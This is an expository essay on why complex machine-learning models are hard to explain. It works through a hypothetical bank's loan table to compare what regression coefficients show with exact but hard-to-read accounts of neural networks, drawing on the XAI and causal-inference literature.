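# Why complex machine-learning models are hard to explain, and how explaining them differs from reading regression coefficients

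## What a trained model is and what people ask when they want it explained

A machine-learning model is a formula that a computer has fitted to past cases so people can apply it to new ones. Explaining such a model means telling someone why it gave a particular output, and the research field devoted to this is called explainable AI, or XAI. The field took its present shape in 2016, when the US defence research agency DARPA began a programme on it and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which some scholars read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and adds that researchers still disagree on what "explainable" and "interpretable" mean.

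Anyone with a copy of a model can list every multiplication and addition behind one of its outputs. For a large model, that list is exact but nearly useless to a person. Linear regression, a standard statistical tool, seems to avoid this problem because it has only a handful of coefficients (the numbers by which it multiplies each input), and people have long practice in reading them. Complex models have nothing as easy to read, so people who want an explanation of one have to construct it.

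### Training, and a table of loans

Training starts with a table of past cases, one per row. One column holds the outcome, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls the label, and the others hold input features, such as income or age. A training algorithm runs the rows through the model, compares each prediction with the label, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. The parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into an output. After training, the model can predict outcomes for cases that have no label yet. Developers choose the type of model, the algorithm and the data, but the algorithm normally sets the parameter values. As Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), developers therefore do not wholly determine how the model solves its problem.

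A hypothetical bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers, with two yes/no features for each: whether the person had high debt and whether they were a new customer.

| Borrowers | Number | Defaulted | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither high debt nor new | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| High debt only | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| New customer only | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Both | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

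Among the bank's existing customers, 5% defaulted whether or not they had high debt. Among new customers, 40% of those with high debt defaulted, compared with 10% of those without it. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

Two yes/no features allow only four kinds of borrower, and for each kind the prediction that minimises the usual measures of error is the share who defaulted. A complex model trained on these records, if it is flexible enough to give each kind its own number, will therefore predict 5%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Debt changes its predictions only for new customers. Real credit models have too many columns for anyone to check by eye, but this table is small enough for a reader to see what the model does and judge any explanation of it.

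The bank refuses a loan when the predicted default rate is above 20%. This limit is a classification threshold, which, as Google notes, is chosen by a person rather than learned in training. So a new customer with high debt is refused a loan because the model predicted 40% and because somebody at the bank set the limit at 20%. An explanation of the model alone would leave out the bank's choice of limit.

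### Four kinds of model

Linear regression is the plainest. It starts from a base number, multiplies each input feature by its coefficient, and adds up the results:

predicted default = b₀ + b₁ × (high debt) + b₂ × (new customer)

The price of a visit to an amusement park that charges 2 euros at the gate and half a euro per hour has the same form. For a yes/no outcome such as default, analysts often use logistic regression, which passes the sum through a curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

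A decision tree sorts cases into groups by a series of questions and predicts, for each final group, the average outcome of the training cases in that group. James et al. (2023), in *Tree-Based Methods*, fit one to the salaries of baseball players. It predicts $165,174 for players with four or fewer years in the major leagues, however many hits they made. For players with five or more years, the prediction also depends on last year's hits: $402,834 for fewer than 118 and $845,346 for 118 or more. Hits matter only for experienced players, just as debt matters only for new customers in the loan table. A tree for the bank would therefore split first on whether the customer is new, and then split only the new customers by debt.

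An ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. In a random forest each tree grows from a different random resample of the data, with only a random few of the features available at each question, and the forest averages the results or takes a vote. In boosting the trees grow one after another, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. The gain in accuracy can be large. James et al. tried to identify 14 types of cancer, and normal tissue, from the activity of 500 genes; a single tree got 45.7% of the cases wrong, and forests of 400 trees did better. The cost is that no single diagram represents the model any longer, and it stops being clear which features matter most to it. (Google's glossary nonetheless lists decision forests as "highly interpretable", which gives some idea of how loosely people use the word.)

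A neural network sends the input features through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate values don't correspond to any column of the original data. One prediction can take millions of multiplications. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a person has no chance of following the exact path from input to prediction.

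### Secrecy, skill and complexity

People call a model a black box when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three reasons for this opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on AI in medicine, calls them intentional concealment, technical illiteracy and cognitive mismatch.

Concealment means that a company or a state keeps the model secret. A well-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Journalists and researchers have argued over its fairness without access to its internals. Technical illiteracy means that the model is open but the reader lacks the training to understand it. Cognitive mismatch is the difficulty that remains for a skilled reader with full access. Training adjusts a great many quantities at once, whether or not they mean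 anything to people, who reason about a few meaningful things at a time.

Disclosure deals with secrecy, and teaching or hiring an expert deals with lack of skill, but neither removes the model's complexity. The best evidence is that developers, who typically have the parameter values and know how to read them, are often the first to call for additional explanations, as Zednik observes. *Explainability*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, adds that access to COMPAS might not settle much, because a model with thousands or millions of parameters would not obviously be easy to audit. The same chapter describes a scorecard that researchers trained on the same data. It has a few factors worth about a point each, so a judge can understand it in full, and its accuracy is similar to that of the commercial tools. Accuracy therefore does not always require complexity, although the chapter expects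 simple models to do worse on many problems.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies Burrell's scheme to the institutions that oversee AI and examines whether disclosure would be enough for each kind of opacity. For complexity, the answer is "partially". The example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which faces more than 1,250 devices, too many for it to review. Sorting them by priority makes the workload manageable but doesn't make any one device easier to understand.

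Whether a model is opaque also depends on who is looking at it. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that the same model can be a glass box to its developers and a black box to a doctor or a customer. Even if a bank opened its files to everyone, its model could still be opaque to most of the people who read them.

### What "why" can mean

A borrower who asks "why did you refuse me?" could be asking how the model computed its output. In the invented bank, the answer is simply that she is a new customer with high debt, the model predicts 40% for such people, and 40% is above the limit.

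She could also be asking why the model learned to treat people like her that way. The bank has to go back to the training data to answer this. Of the 100 past borrowers who were new and had high debt, 40 defaulted, and the algorithm adjusted the parameters to match. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) makes the same distinction between a model's operation phase, where one asks which main factors led to an output, and its learning phase, where one asks how those factors came to matter as much as they do. The two questions are easy to confuse in practice. In an example from *Explainability*, a model of reoffending treats people differently below and above the ages of 24 and 40. Naming these cutoffs to a judge explains a score, but not why the cutoffs fall at those ages, which depends on the algorithm and the data.

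Zednik remarks that many people who want a system explained need to look at the environment where it learned more than at its inner workings. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. All the photographs of friendly tanks came from sunny days and all those of enemy tanks from cloudy days, so the network sorted them correctly by using the weather.

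The weather pattern was real in the photographs but had nothing to do with tanks. The borrower might likewise be asking whether the model's pattern is true of the world. High debt may indeed push new customers into default. Or perhaps the bank had already turned away the riskier of its indebted existing customers, so only the safe ones appear in its records and debt looks harmless among them. Both explanations are consistent with the 1,000 rows and with a model that reproduces those rows perfectly.

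Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in the model or in the explanation can close this gap. Checking that a model is reliable means comparing its predictions with outcomes, and checking that an explanation is faithful means comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so both can show perfect agreement while the mechanism stays unknown. The result is still a hypothesis that someone could test. The argument rests on the logic of the two checks rather than on an experiment, and it seems right within its scope, which is claims about causes. For prediction alone, Oh and Jin accept that a good record is reason enough to believe a model's output, and the bank can build that record by testing the model on later borrowers. If the bank tells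 a customer that her debt would *make* her default, it is making a causal claim and needs evidence from outside the model.

People make that larger claim without noticing. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes this habit in business research, where researchers use a method that shows how a feature changes the *predicted* outcome, then report the result as a finding about the outcome itself, sometimes just by dropping the word "predicted".

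### One borrower, a group, or the whole model

Explanations also differ in how many predictions they cover, and a local explanation covers only one. For the refused borrower, it might attribute the prediction of 40% to being new to the lender and having high debt, and add that with only one of the two the prediction would have been 10% or less. Many local methods assign each feature a share of the prediction. Shapley values are a prominent example.

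A global explanation covers the whole model. With four kinds of borrower, the bank could hand over the table, but *Methods Overview* describes the usual global methods for larger models as reporting average behaviour, which can mislead. Across all 1,000 borrowers, the bank's model predicts default for about 17% of people with high debt and 7% of people without, a gap of some ten percentage points. That gap doesn't apply to any borrower in the table, because debt changes the prediction by thirty points for new customers and not at all for existing ones.

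A group explanation covers the predictions for a set of cases that share stated feature values. An example is "Among new customers, high debt raises the prediction from 10% to 40%." *Scope of Interpretability*, from an earlier edition of Molnar's book, gives two ways to produce such a statement: applying a global method to the group as if it were the complete data set, or explaining each member separately and pooling the results. According to the same chapter, people probably can't picture even a linear model with five features all at once. Local explanations are more promising, it suggests, because a complicated model can behave simply near a single case. Apartment prices may not rise in a straight line with size, but for a particular apartment of 100 square metres, they may do so between 90 and 110.

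Which of these is useful depends on who is asking. Zednik considers the people involved with a loan-risk system much like the invented bank's. The clerk who types in a date of birth needs to know what format it takes. The employee who acts on the output needs to know that 0.794 means a high risk. An outside examiner wants to find out whether the system has learned to associate a foreign birthplace with default, and a developer who has to correct that association needs to know which internal variables to change. The applicant wants to know what counted against her.

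The invented bank has to answer to at least two such people: the new customer with high debt whose loan it refused, and the reviewer who must decide whether refusals like hers are sound. The bank could give either of them the complete arithmetic, but they need a different kind of explanation.

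## What a regression coefficient explains, and what it does not

The bank could avoid constructing an explanation by using a linear regression instead. The regression's base number, called the intercept, is the prediction for a case whose features are all zero. A coefficient is the change in the prediction when its feature rises by one unit and all the other features stay the same. Salih and Wang (2024) give this standard reading in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* before they criticise it. For a yes/no feature, one unit is the step from no to yes.

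The usual way to find these numbers is least squares, which picks the ones that make the squared differences between predictions and outcomes add up to as little as possible. If a default counts as 1 and a repaid loan as 0, the 1,000 loans give this formula, in percentage points:

predicted default = 1.4 + 10.8 × (high debt) + 13.4 × (new customer)

For the refused borrower, the formula gives 1.4 + 10.8 + 13.4 = 25.6%, which is over the bank's limit of 20%. This explanation fits on one line, and the borrower can check it herself. But 40% of past borrowers like her defaulted, and the formula is also wrong about the other three kinds of borrower.

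| Borrowers | Regression predicts | Actually defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high debt nor new | 1.4% | 5% |
| High debt only | 12.2% | 5% |
| New customer only | 14.8% | 10% |
| Both | 25.6% | 40% |

The regression can't do better, because it has to add the same amount for high debt whoever the borrower is. With a risk limit of 20%, it would refuse the same people as the complex model, so a bank that compared only the decisions would not notice any difference. But an existing customer with high debt would read that her debt adds 10.8 points to her risk, even though existing customers with high debt defaulted no more often than those without it.

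### Where the 10.8 comes from

The simple gap between borrowers with and without high debt is 9.5 points. The coefficient differs because least squares uses only the part of each feature that the other features cannot predict. This is called partialling out, and economists call the result the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem. *On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (Varaksin and Panov, 2012) proves it for two and three features.

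With two features, x₁ and x₂, the argument is short. Fit a regression that predicts x₁ from x₂, and call the leftover, the part of x₁ that this regression misses, x₁*. The leftover has no correlation with x₂, because least squares has already removed everything a straight line could. Now write the outcome as y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + e, where e is the error. Least squares also leaves e uncorrelated with both features, and therefore with x₁*. Taking the covariance of each side with x₁* (covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together) makes the x₂ term and the error term vanish:

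cov(x₁*, y) = b₁ × cov(x₁*, x₁) = b₁ × var(x₁*)

Hence b₁ = cov(x₁*, y) / var(x₁*), which is the slope from a regression of the outcome on the leftover alone.

In the loan table, a third of existing customers and a quarter of new ones have high debt. The leftover is therefore 2/3 for an existing customer with high debt and −1/3 for one without. For new customers it is 3/4 and −1/4. The top of the fraction is the sum of the leftovers of everyone who defaulted. Existing customers contribute 10 × 2/3 − 20 × 1/3, which is zero, and new customers contribute 40 × 3/4 − 30 × 1/4, which is 22.5. The bottom is the sum of the squared leftovers of all borrowers, which is 133.3 for existing customers plus 75 for new ones, or 208.3. The fraction is therefore 22.5 / 208.3 = 0.108, or 10.8 points.

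The same sums show that 10.8 is an average of the effects in the two groups:

0.64 × 0 + 0.36 × 30 = 10.8

The weights are each group's share of the 208.3. Existing customers make up 60% of the borrowers but get 64% of the weight, because they are split more evenly between people with and without debt. Nobody at the bank chose these weights. Another bank with 400 existing and 600 new customers, but the same share of indebted people in each group and the same default rate for each kind of borrower, would have a debt coefficient of 16.8.

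### Four ways to use one number

The first use of the coefficient, 10.8, is to compute predictions. This requires only the formula and is always exact. For a mortgage applicant who wants to know what weakened the application, multiplying each coefficient by the applicant's own value gives amounts that add up, with the intercept, to the applicant's prediction. Salih and Wang, who give this example, are therefore mistaken to say that linear regression offers no explanation of individual cases. They are right, though, that each coefficient averages over all the training cases, so an exact account of the prediction can still be a poor account of people like the applicant.

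The number also measures how sensitive the prediction is to debt, since changing anyone's debt from no to yes raises the prediction by 10.8 points. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of why some models are easy to understand, points out that only linear functions respond to the same change in the same way everywhere. Many neural networks are linear within small regions, but their coefficients differ from region to region. Logistic regression keeps this property only on the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment. If an input has a coefficient of 1, increasing it by one unit raises one borrower's chance of default from 5% to 12.5% and another's from 50% to 73%.

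The sensitivity reading also requires that no other term in the formula contains the same feature. The bank could repair its regression by adding a term for the combination of the two features:

predicted default = 5 + 0 × (high debt) + 5 × (new customer) + 30 × (high debt and new)

This matches all four default rates, but the coefficient for debt is now zero. That zero is the effect of debt for existing customers only. For a new customer, changing the debt also changes the combined term, which the standard reading assumes is fixed. A reader who applies the standard reading will wrongly conclude that debt doesn't matter.

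As a summary of the data, the coefficient requires the reader to know what it averages. Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy (2021), in *Comment on "Statistical Modeling"*, note that least squares finds the best linear approximation to the true relation whatever shape that relation has, so an analyst can use it without believing that the world is linear. "Best" refers to the predictions, however. Kunievsky (2025), in *Linear Regression in a Nonlinear World*, objects that a formula can come close to the right level of the outcome and still be a poor guide to how the outcome changes with one feature. The loan regression is an example. No additive formula fits the 1,000 rows better, and its 10.8 is not true of any borrower. (Each of its predictions is also a weighted sum of past outcomes, which is a different kind of summary.)

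Finally, people read the coefficient as a causal effect, as if clearing the debt would lower the risk of default by 10.8 points. Whether that reading is justified depends more on the design of the study than on the fit. According to Arnold, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention*, the other features in the regression must together remove every misleading association between the feature and the outcome, without removing any part of the effect itself or creating new misleading associations. We cannot tell from the 1,000 rows whether the features meet these conditions.

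### Features that move together

Features seldom vary independently, so it is often hard to imagine one changing while every other feature stays the same. Varaksin and Panov examine illness and air pollution in 19 boroughs of St Petersburg. The outcome is the number of cases of disease per 1,000 adults a year, and one unit of a pollutant is its maximum permitted concentration. In separate regressions, one more unit of carbon monoxide is associated with 579 more cases, and one more unit of nitrogen dioxide with 416. When both pollutants are in one regression, the coefficients fall to 390 and 191. The combined regression appears to divide the association with illness between the two pollutants.

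That interpretation fails once sulphur dioxide is included. When sulphur dioxide is the only pollutant in the regression, its coefficient is 52. When carbon monoxide is also in the regression, the coefficient for sulphur dioxide falls to −278 and the one for carbon monoxide rises to 1,047. Read as separate effects, these coefficients would mean that sulphur dioxide protects people and that carbon monoxide is nearly twice as harmful as it seemed.

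The arithmetic is correct. The two pollutants have a correlation of 0.73, and a borough with one more unit of sulphur dioxide has on average 0.316 more units of carbon monoxide. When sulphur dioxide is the only feature, its coefficient therefore also includes 0.316 times carbon monoxide's coefficient of 1,047. The total, −278 + 0.316 × 1,047, is about 53, which matches the original 52 apart from rounding. The −278 means that among boroughs with similar carbon monoxide, those with more sulphur dioxide had less illness. With only 19 boroughs, a few unusual ones could produce that result.

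Varaksin and Panov conclude that the coefficients of correlated features have no natural interpretation except as slopes on the part of each feature that the other features don't linearly predict. That seems a little too severe, since sometimes that part is exactly what a person wants to know about. A lender may ask whether debt still predicts default among people with the same income. People go wrong when they read the coefficient as the effect of the whole feature.

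Researchers often put several correlated measures of socioeconomic position into one regression and treat each coefficient as that measure's independent effect. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* points out that no coefficient then captures what the measures have in common. If this common part is the core of social position, the researchers have unknowingly assumed that the core has no effect. The regression still uses the common part to predict, so it can predict well even when every coefficient looks small.

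### Curved relations

Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a European tourist city, which rise with the temperature until the middle of summer and then fall. A single coefficient has to describe both halves, so its value depends on which days are in the data. A formula in *Interpretation of Linear Regression Coefficients Under Mean Model Miss-Specifications* (Brannath and Scharpenberg, 2014) makes this dependence precise. For example, the same true relation, y = 1 + x + x², gives a fitted slope of +1 in a population where x follows a bell curve centred on 0, and −1 in a population where the bell curve is centred on −1.

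Brannath and Scharpenberg propose an interpretation that holds despite this. Roughly, the size of the coefficient is a conservative estimate of how much the average outcome could change, per unit change in the feature's average, if the make-up of the population changed. This might help someone planning for a whole population, but it doesn't tell an individual borrower much.

According to Kunievsky, for a coefficient to be at least an average of the true slopes, the features must be related to one another in a straight line, though the outcome can depend on them in any smooth way. If the average of the feature of interest is a linear function of the other features, its coefficient is a weighted average of the slopes at different points. The weights are positive and are larger for groups in which the feature varies more. The loan table meets this condition automatically, because a line always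 fits two points (existing and new customers). Kunievsky credits Angrist and Krueger (1999) with the corresponding result for features that take a few separate values.

When the condition fails, the coefficient can be far from any average of slopes. Kunievsky simulated a million cases at a time, 300 times over. In one simulation, the feature grows exponentially with a second feature, the control, and the true slope is exactly 1 for every case, but the regression gives 1.997. The outcome also contains a term that grows exponentially with the control. A straight-line adjustment for the control cannot account for that term, so the regression attributes its effect to the feature of interest, which has nearly the same shape. In another simulation, the feature has no effect on the outcome, but its coefficient is −0.512.

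Kunievsky built these artificial cases to show the problem at its worst, but he expects the same thing in ordinary research. For example, income grows roughly exponentially with years of schooling, so a study of how parents' income affects their children's education will probably overstate the effect of income if it makes only a straight-line adjustment for the parents' own education. One remedy is to estimate how the feature of interest depends on the controls, including any curvature, and add that estimate to the regression. Kunievsky admits that someone able to do this might ask why they are still using a linear regression. He replies that it is stable and uses limited data efficiently.

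Even when the condition holds, the result is only an average. In the loan table it holds perfectly, and the average is 10.8.

### Reading every coefficient as a cause

Medical papers often describe the patients in their first table and list regression coefficients in their second. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all those coefficients as effects of the same kind.

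Arnold and colleagues illustrate the problem with blood clots in cancer patients. Suppose researchers want to know how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot. Large tumours make doctors more likely to give chemotherapy and probably also make clots more likely, so the regression has to include tumour size, along with age, sex and the site of the tumour. It has to leave out platelet count, because chemotherapy affects clotting partly through it. If these assumptions are right, the coefficient for chemotherapy estimates its effect. But the coefficient for tumour size does not estimate the full effect of tumour size, because large tumours affect clotting partly by making chemotherapy more likely, and the regression holds chemotherapy fixed. DAGitty's *The Table 2 Fallacy* shows the same problem with only two features, an exposure and a common cause of the exposure and the outcome. The regression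 that gives the effect of the exposure does not in general give the effect of the common cause.

A regression built for prediction explains even less. Arnold and colleagues describe one that started with twenty candidate features and kept two, the tumour's site and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood only after clotting has begun. D-dimer is useful for predicting clots because it is a sign of one, but for the same reason a doctor can't learn from it how to prevent them. Arnold and colleagues also advise against ranking the features of such a model by their contribution, since the size and sign of each coefficient depend on which other features are in the model. In the loan regression, for example, the coefficient for being new (13.4) is larger than the one for high debt (10.8), yet high debt goes with a default rate 30 points higher among new customers, while being new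 goes with a rate only 5 points higher among people without high debt.

These misreadings have come close to affecting patients and policy. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies a New Zealand heart disease model to a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Her predicted five-year risk is 11%, but it falls to 8% if the medication entry is changed to "no". She should not stop taking the medication. Doctors probably prescribed it to people who had already had high blood pressure, and the model's features did not include that history. In a British study of more than 17 million adults, current smokers had a lower predicted risk of death from covid-19 than non-smokers, probably because the regression also held fixed the lung diseases that smoking causes. The researchers warned against a causal reading, but according to van Geloven and colleagues,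 policy-makers in France still came close to leaving smokers out of the measures that protected vulnerable people.

The mistake is still common in medical research, according to a review by Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026), *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*. They still defend the tables. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, when nobody knew which patients were in danger, a list of features associated with severe disease was valuable even though it established no causes. They recommend writing that a feature "was associated with" an outcome and avoiding words such as "protective". *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, is stricter and treats the other coefficients in a study of one exposure as not worth reporting. The two recommendations are compatible because the first applies to exploratory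 studies, where all the coefficients are useful as descriptions, and the second applies to studies that estimate a single effect.

The stroke guide adds that a regression with one coefficient for the exposure assumes the effect is the same in every group. The effect of debt plainly differs between groups, so even if the bank's borrowers had received their debts by lottery, 10.8 would be an average effect and could not be used to predict what would happen to a particular person.

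### Coefficients beside a neural network

Some lenders want to keep the regression coefficients and use a neural network to capture what the coefficients miss. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026) build such a model in *FINDR* and measure how much of its behaviour the coefficients account for.

Their model adds an ordinary linear formula to the output of a neural network to get the log-odds of default. Without a constraint, the network could learn some of the linear pattern, and the coefficients would then depend on an arbitrary split of that pattern between the formula and the network. So the method removes from the network's internal variables everything that a linear formula in the same features could reproduce. This is partialling out again, applied to the network, and it leaves the whole linear pattern to the coefficients.

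Medina-Olivares and colleagues then compute the linear part's share of the variation in the log-odds. They also count how often the linear part alone would lead to a different decision from the full model. Finally, for each feature, they shift every applicant's value slightly in the direction that should raise risk according to its coefficient, and count how often the full model's predicted risk falls instead. The table gives results for five of their eight public credit datasets, without the fairness penalty that the study also tests. Accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

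| Dataset | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, FINDR | Linear part's share | Different decisions | Wrong direction, worst feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 0.589 | 0.597 | 98.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| MyHome | 0.615 | 0.616 | 93.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| UK Credit | 0.712 | 0.722 | 74.9% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Taiwan | 0.722 | 0.774 | 52.7% | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.669 | 0.850 | 39.9% | 3.4% | 21.5% |

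A reader who knows the MyHome coefficients knows nearly everything about the model. The Taiwan coefficients are just as easy to read, but they give the wrong decision for about one client in twelve, and one of them has the wrong sign for almost half the clients. The loan regression is more like Taiwan than MyHome. Its predictions account for 59% of the variation in default rates (in percentage points, not log-odds) among the four kinds of borrower.

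The two versions agree on every decision for UK Credit by approving practically everybody. The study counts a decision as a refusal when the predicted risk reaches 50%, and few applicants, if any, would get near that under either version, since only 4% of the people in the dataset defaulted. A real lender would set the limit much lower, and given the 42.9% in the last column, the two versions might then disagree on some decisions.

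The neural network was little more accurate than plain logistic regression on six of the eight datasets, but logistic regression was much less accurate on the Give Me Some Credit data. A lender would therefore need to test both models on its own data to know how much accuracy it gives up by staying with logistic regression.

### Is a linear model easier to understand?

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described two cultures in his field. Statisticians in the first assume an explicit model of how the data came about and draw conclusions from its parameters. Those in the second choose whichever method best predicts new cases and look for insight afterwards. Breiman sided with the second. He argued that conclusions drawn from a model's parameters are about the model, and may be wrong about the world if the model describes nature poorly.

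Bonvini and colleagues agree that regression coefficients can mislead, but they don't think a complex model solves the problem. In their view, a regression misleads only people who take it as a description of how nature works, and it is still usable as an approximation. Complex models carry the same risk, because the tools that explain them produce a weight for each feature that looks much like a coefficient. If Y causes X and an analyst predicts Y from X, readers may take any measure of X's importance to mean that X causes Y, which is false whatever the model. Bonvini and colleagues suspect that this misreading is common but say they have not checked. The mistake made by the business researchers who reported changes in a *predicted* outcome as changes in the outcome itself suggests that the suspicion is right.

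Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the assumption that linear models are easy to understand. He distinguishes several things people might mean by "easy to understand". One is that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, which is impossible with thousands of features. Another is that each part of the model has a meaning, which is not true if the features are obscure. To match the accuracy of a neural network, a linear model often needs heavily processed features built by specialists, whereas the network can start from nearly raw data. The linear model's coefficients may then multiply quantities that nobody can describe. The coefficients are also sensitive to which features the model includes. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the features include old age, infancy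 and weak immunity.

Räz replies that every kind of model gets harder to understand as features multiply, so the problem is not specific to linear models. He grants the points about processed features and fragility, but thinks they concern how the model relates to the world. He is asking how well a person can grasp the function that the model computes, and he is right that linear models have advantages there, because their parameters translate directly into behaviour and the contributions add up. The bank's reviewer, however, has to decide whether refusals are sound, which depends on how the model relates to the world, so Lipton's objections still apply to her. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of simple models, uses Lipton's categories but treats the size and sign of a linear weight as direct indications of a feature's contribution. That is correct for the model's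 calculation, but reading the weights as effects in the world would imply, in the St Petersburg example, that sulphur dioxide improves health.

Processed features can still be easy to understand, though. An analyst who has kept the original scale can convert the coefficients of rescaled features back, which answers Salih and Wang's worry that such features no longer have units. Lipton himself mentions that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression partly because people can interpret it, and gives it ranges of values, such as bands of debt ratio, as inputs. Each band has its own coefficient, so the model can approximate a curved relationship, and a borrower can still see which band she is in.

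## Exact accounts that tell a reader little

The bank's regression was easy to read but gave the wrong default rate for all four kinds of borrower. A neural network with two neurons gets all four right:

risk = 0.05 + 0.05 × max(0, new) + 0.30 × max(0, debt + new − 1)

The variables debt and new are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each max(0, …) is a neuron that passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Engineers call this rule ReLU, for rectified linear unit, and say a neuron is on when its input is positive. The second neuron is on only for new customers with high debt, so it supplies the interaction that the regression missed.

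This network is easy to understand because it is tiny. Researchers have found several ways to describe much larger networks just as exactly, but the descriptions are usually no easier to understand than the networks themselves.

### Every step of the arithmetic

The full calculation for the refused borrower is short. The first neuron receives 1 and passes on 1. The second receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and also passes on 1. The output is 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.40.

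A larger network repeats these operations in every layer. Each layer takes in a list of numbers x and computes z = Wx + b, where W is the layer's table of weights and b is its list of constants. It then passes on max(0, z) for each entry of z.

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, trained a network of this kind on about 7,900 credit records from FICO, with 35 features each. It had four layers of 40 neurons, which is very small by today's standards, and one prediction took 6,240 multiplications. A person doing one multiplication a second would get the right score in under two hours, but would not know which of the applicant's features produced it. Every neuron in the first layer mixes all 35 features, so no later number in the calculation belongs to a single feature.

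### A separate regression for each region

The calculation becomes much shorter once we know which neurons are on. For the refused borrower both are, so we can drop the max signs and collect terms:

risk = −0.25 + 0.30 × debt + 0.35 × new

Where debt + new is below 1, the second neuron is off, and the coefficients are 0 for debt and 0.05 for new. The network is therefore a set of linear regressions, each valid in its own region of the input space.

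Sudjianto and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks of any depth. With two hidden layers, for example, the coefficients in a region are

w = W₂ D₂ W₁ D₁ W₀

where each W is a layer's table of weights and each D is a table that keeps the neurons that are on and deletes those that are off. All inputs that switch on the same neurons belong to the same region. The formula is exact, and it gives each applicant one coefficient per feature, which looks like just what she would want.

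Even in the loan network, though, these coefficients are awkward to read. The intercept is −25%, which is impossible as a risk. The network predicts 5% for somebody with neither feature, because that person is in a different region. An existing customer with high debt is exactly on the boundary, where debt + new equals 1 and the neuron's input is zero. Sudjianto and colleagues count a neuron as on in this case, which gives the customer a debt coefficient of 0.30, although the prediction would still be 5% without the debt. Counting the neuron as off gives a coefficient of 0, and both formulas reproduce the prediction exactly.

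The coefficients can also change when no prediction does. Suppose training had produced this network instead:

risk = 0.05 + 0.05 × max(0, new) + 0.60 × max(0, debt + new − 1.5)

It gives the same four predictions, but the refused borrower's coefficients are now 0.60 for debt and 0.65 for new. They measure how steeply the network's output rises close to her inputs, at values such as "0.9 of a high debt" that no borrower can have. The problem is smaller for features like income, because real applicants have values in between.

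In larger networks, the number of regions is also a problem. Even a toy network that Sudjianto and colleagues set up by hand, with two inputs and six neurons, has 22 regions. For their trained networks, they counted only the regions that contained training cases. The last column gives the share of those regions that contained a single case or only cases with the same outcome.

| Data | Training cases (about) | Hidden neurons | Regions with training cases | One case or one outcome |
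|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy rings of points | 1,600 | 160 | 530 | 84.9% |
| Boston house prices | 400 | 40 | 155 | 52.9% |
| FICO credit records | 7,900 | 160 | 7,423 | 98.2% |

For the house prices, the last column means that 82 of the 155 regions contained one house. For the credit records, the study does not separate regions with one applicant from regions where every applicant had the same outcome. But with 7,423 regions and about 7,900 applicants, at least 6,900 regions must have held exactly one applicant. Most applicants therefore had a regression that applied to nobody else in the data. The regressions for all the regions contain about 267,000 numbers, about forty times as many as the network has parameters and nearly as many as the table it was trained on.

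Sudjianto and colleagues regard such tiny regions as a sign of overfitting, so they merge neighbouring regions that have similar coefficients and fit a new regression to each merged group. On the FICO data this left a single logistic regression, and over 100 repetitions the merged models predicted slightly better on average than the networks (an AUC of 0.805 against 0.800). A network for home loans, with ten neurons and 62 regions, was reduced to three regressions and also improved a little. In the regression for the weakest borrowers, the most important feature was whether they were already behind on their payments, which is something a loan officer can use. The three regressions are easier to read than the original 62 regions, but they are new models and don't reproduce the network's predictions exactly.

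Later work has made a complete list of regions look even less practical. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) compares six definitions of a region and proves that counting regions is #P-hard under all six, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle. For most of the definitions, even approximating the count is NP-hard once the network has two or more hidden layers, so no known method is fast for every network. These are worst-case results. Networks trained in the ordinary way seem to have fewer regions, and the paper leaves open whether faster methods exist for them.

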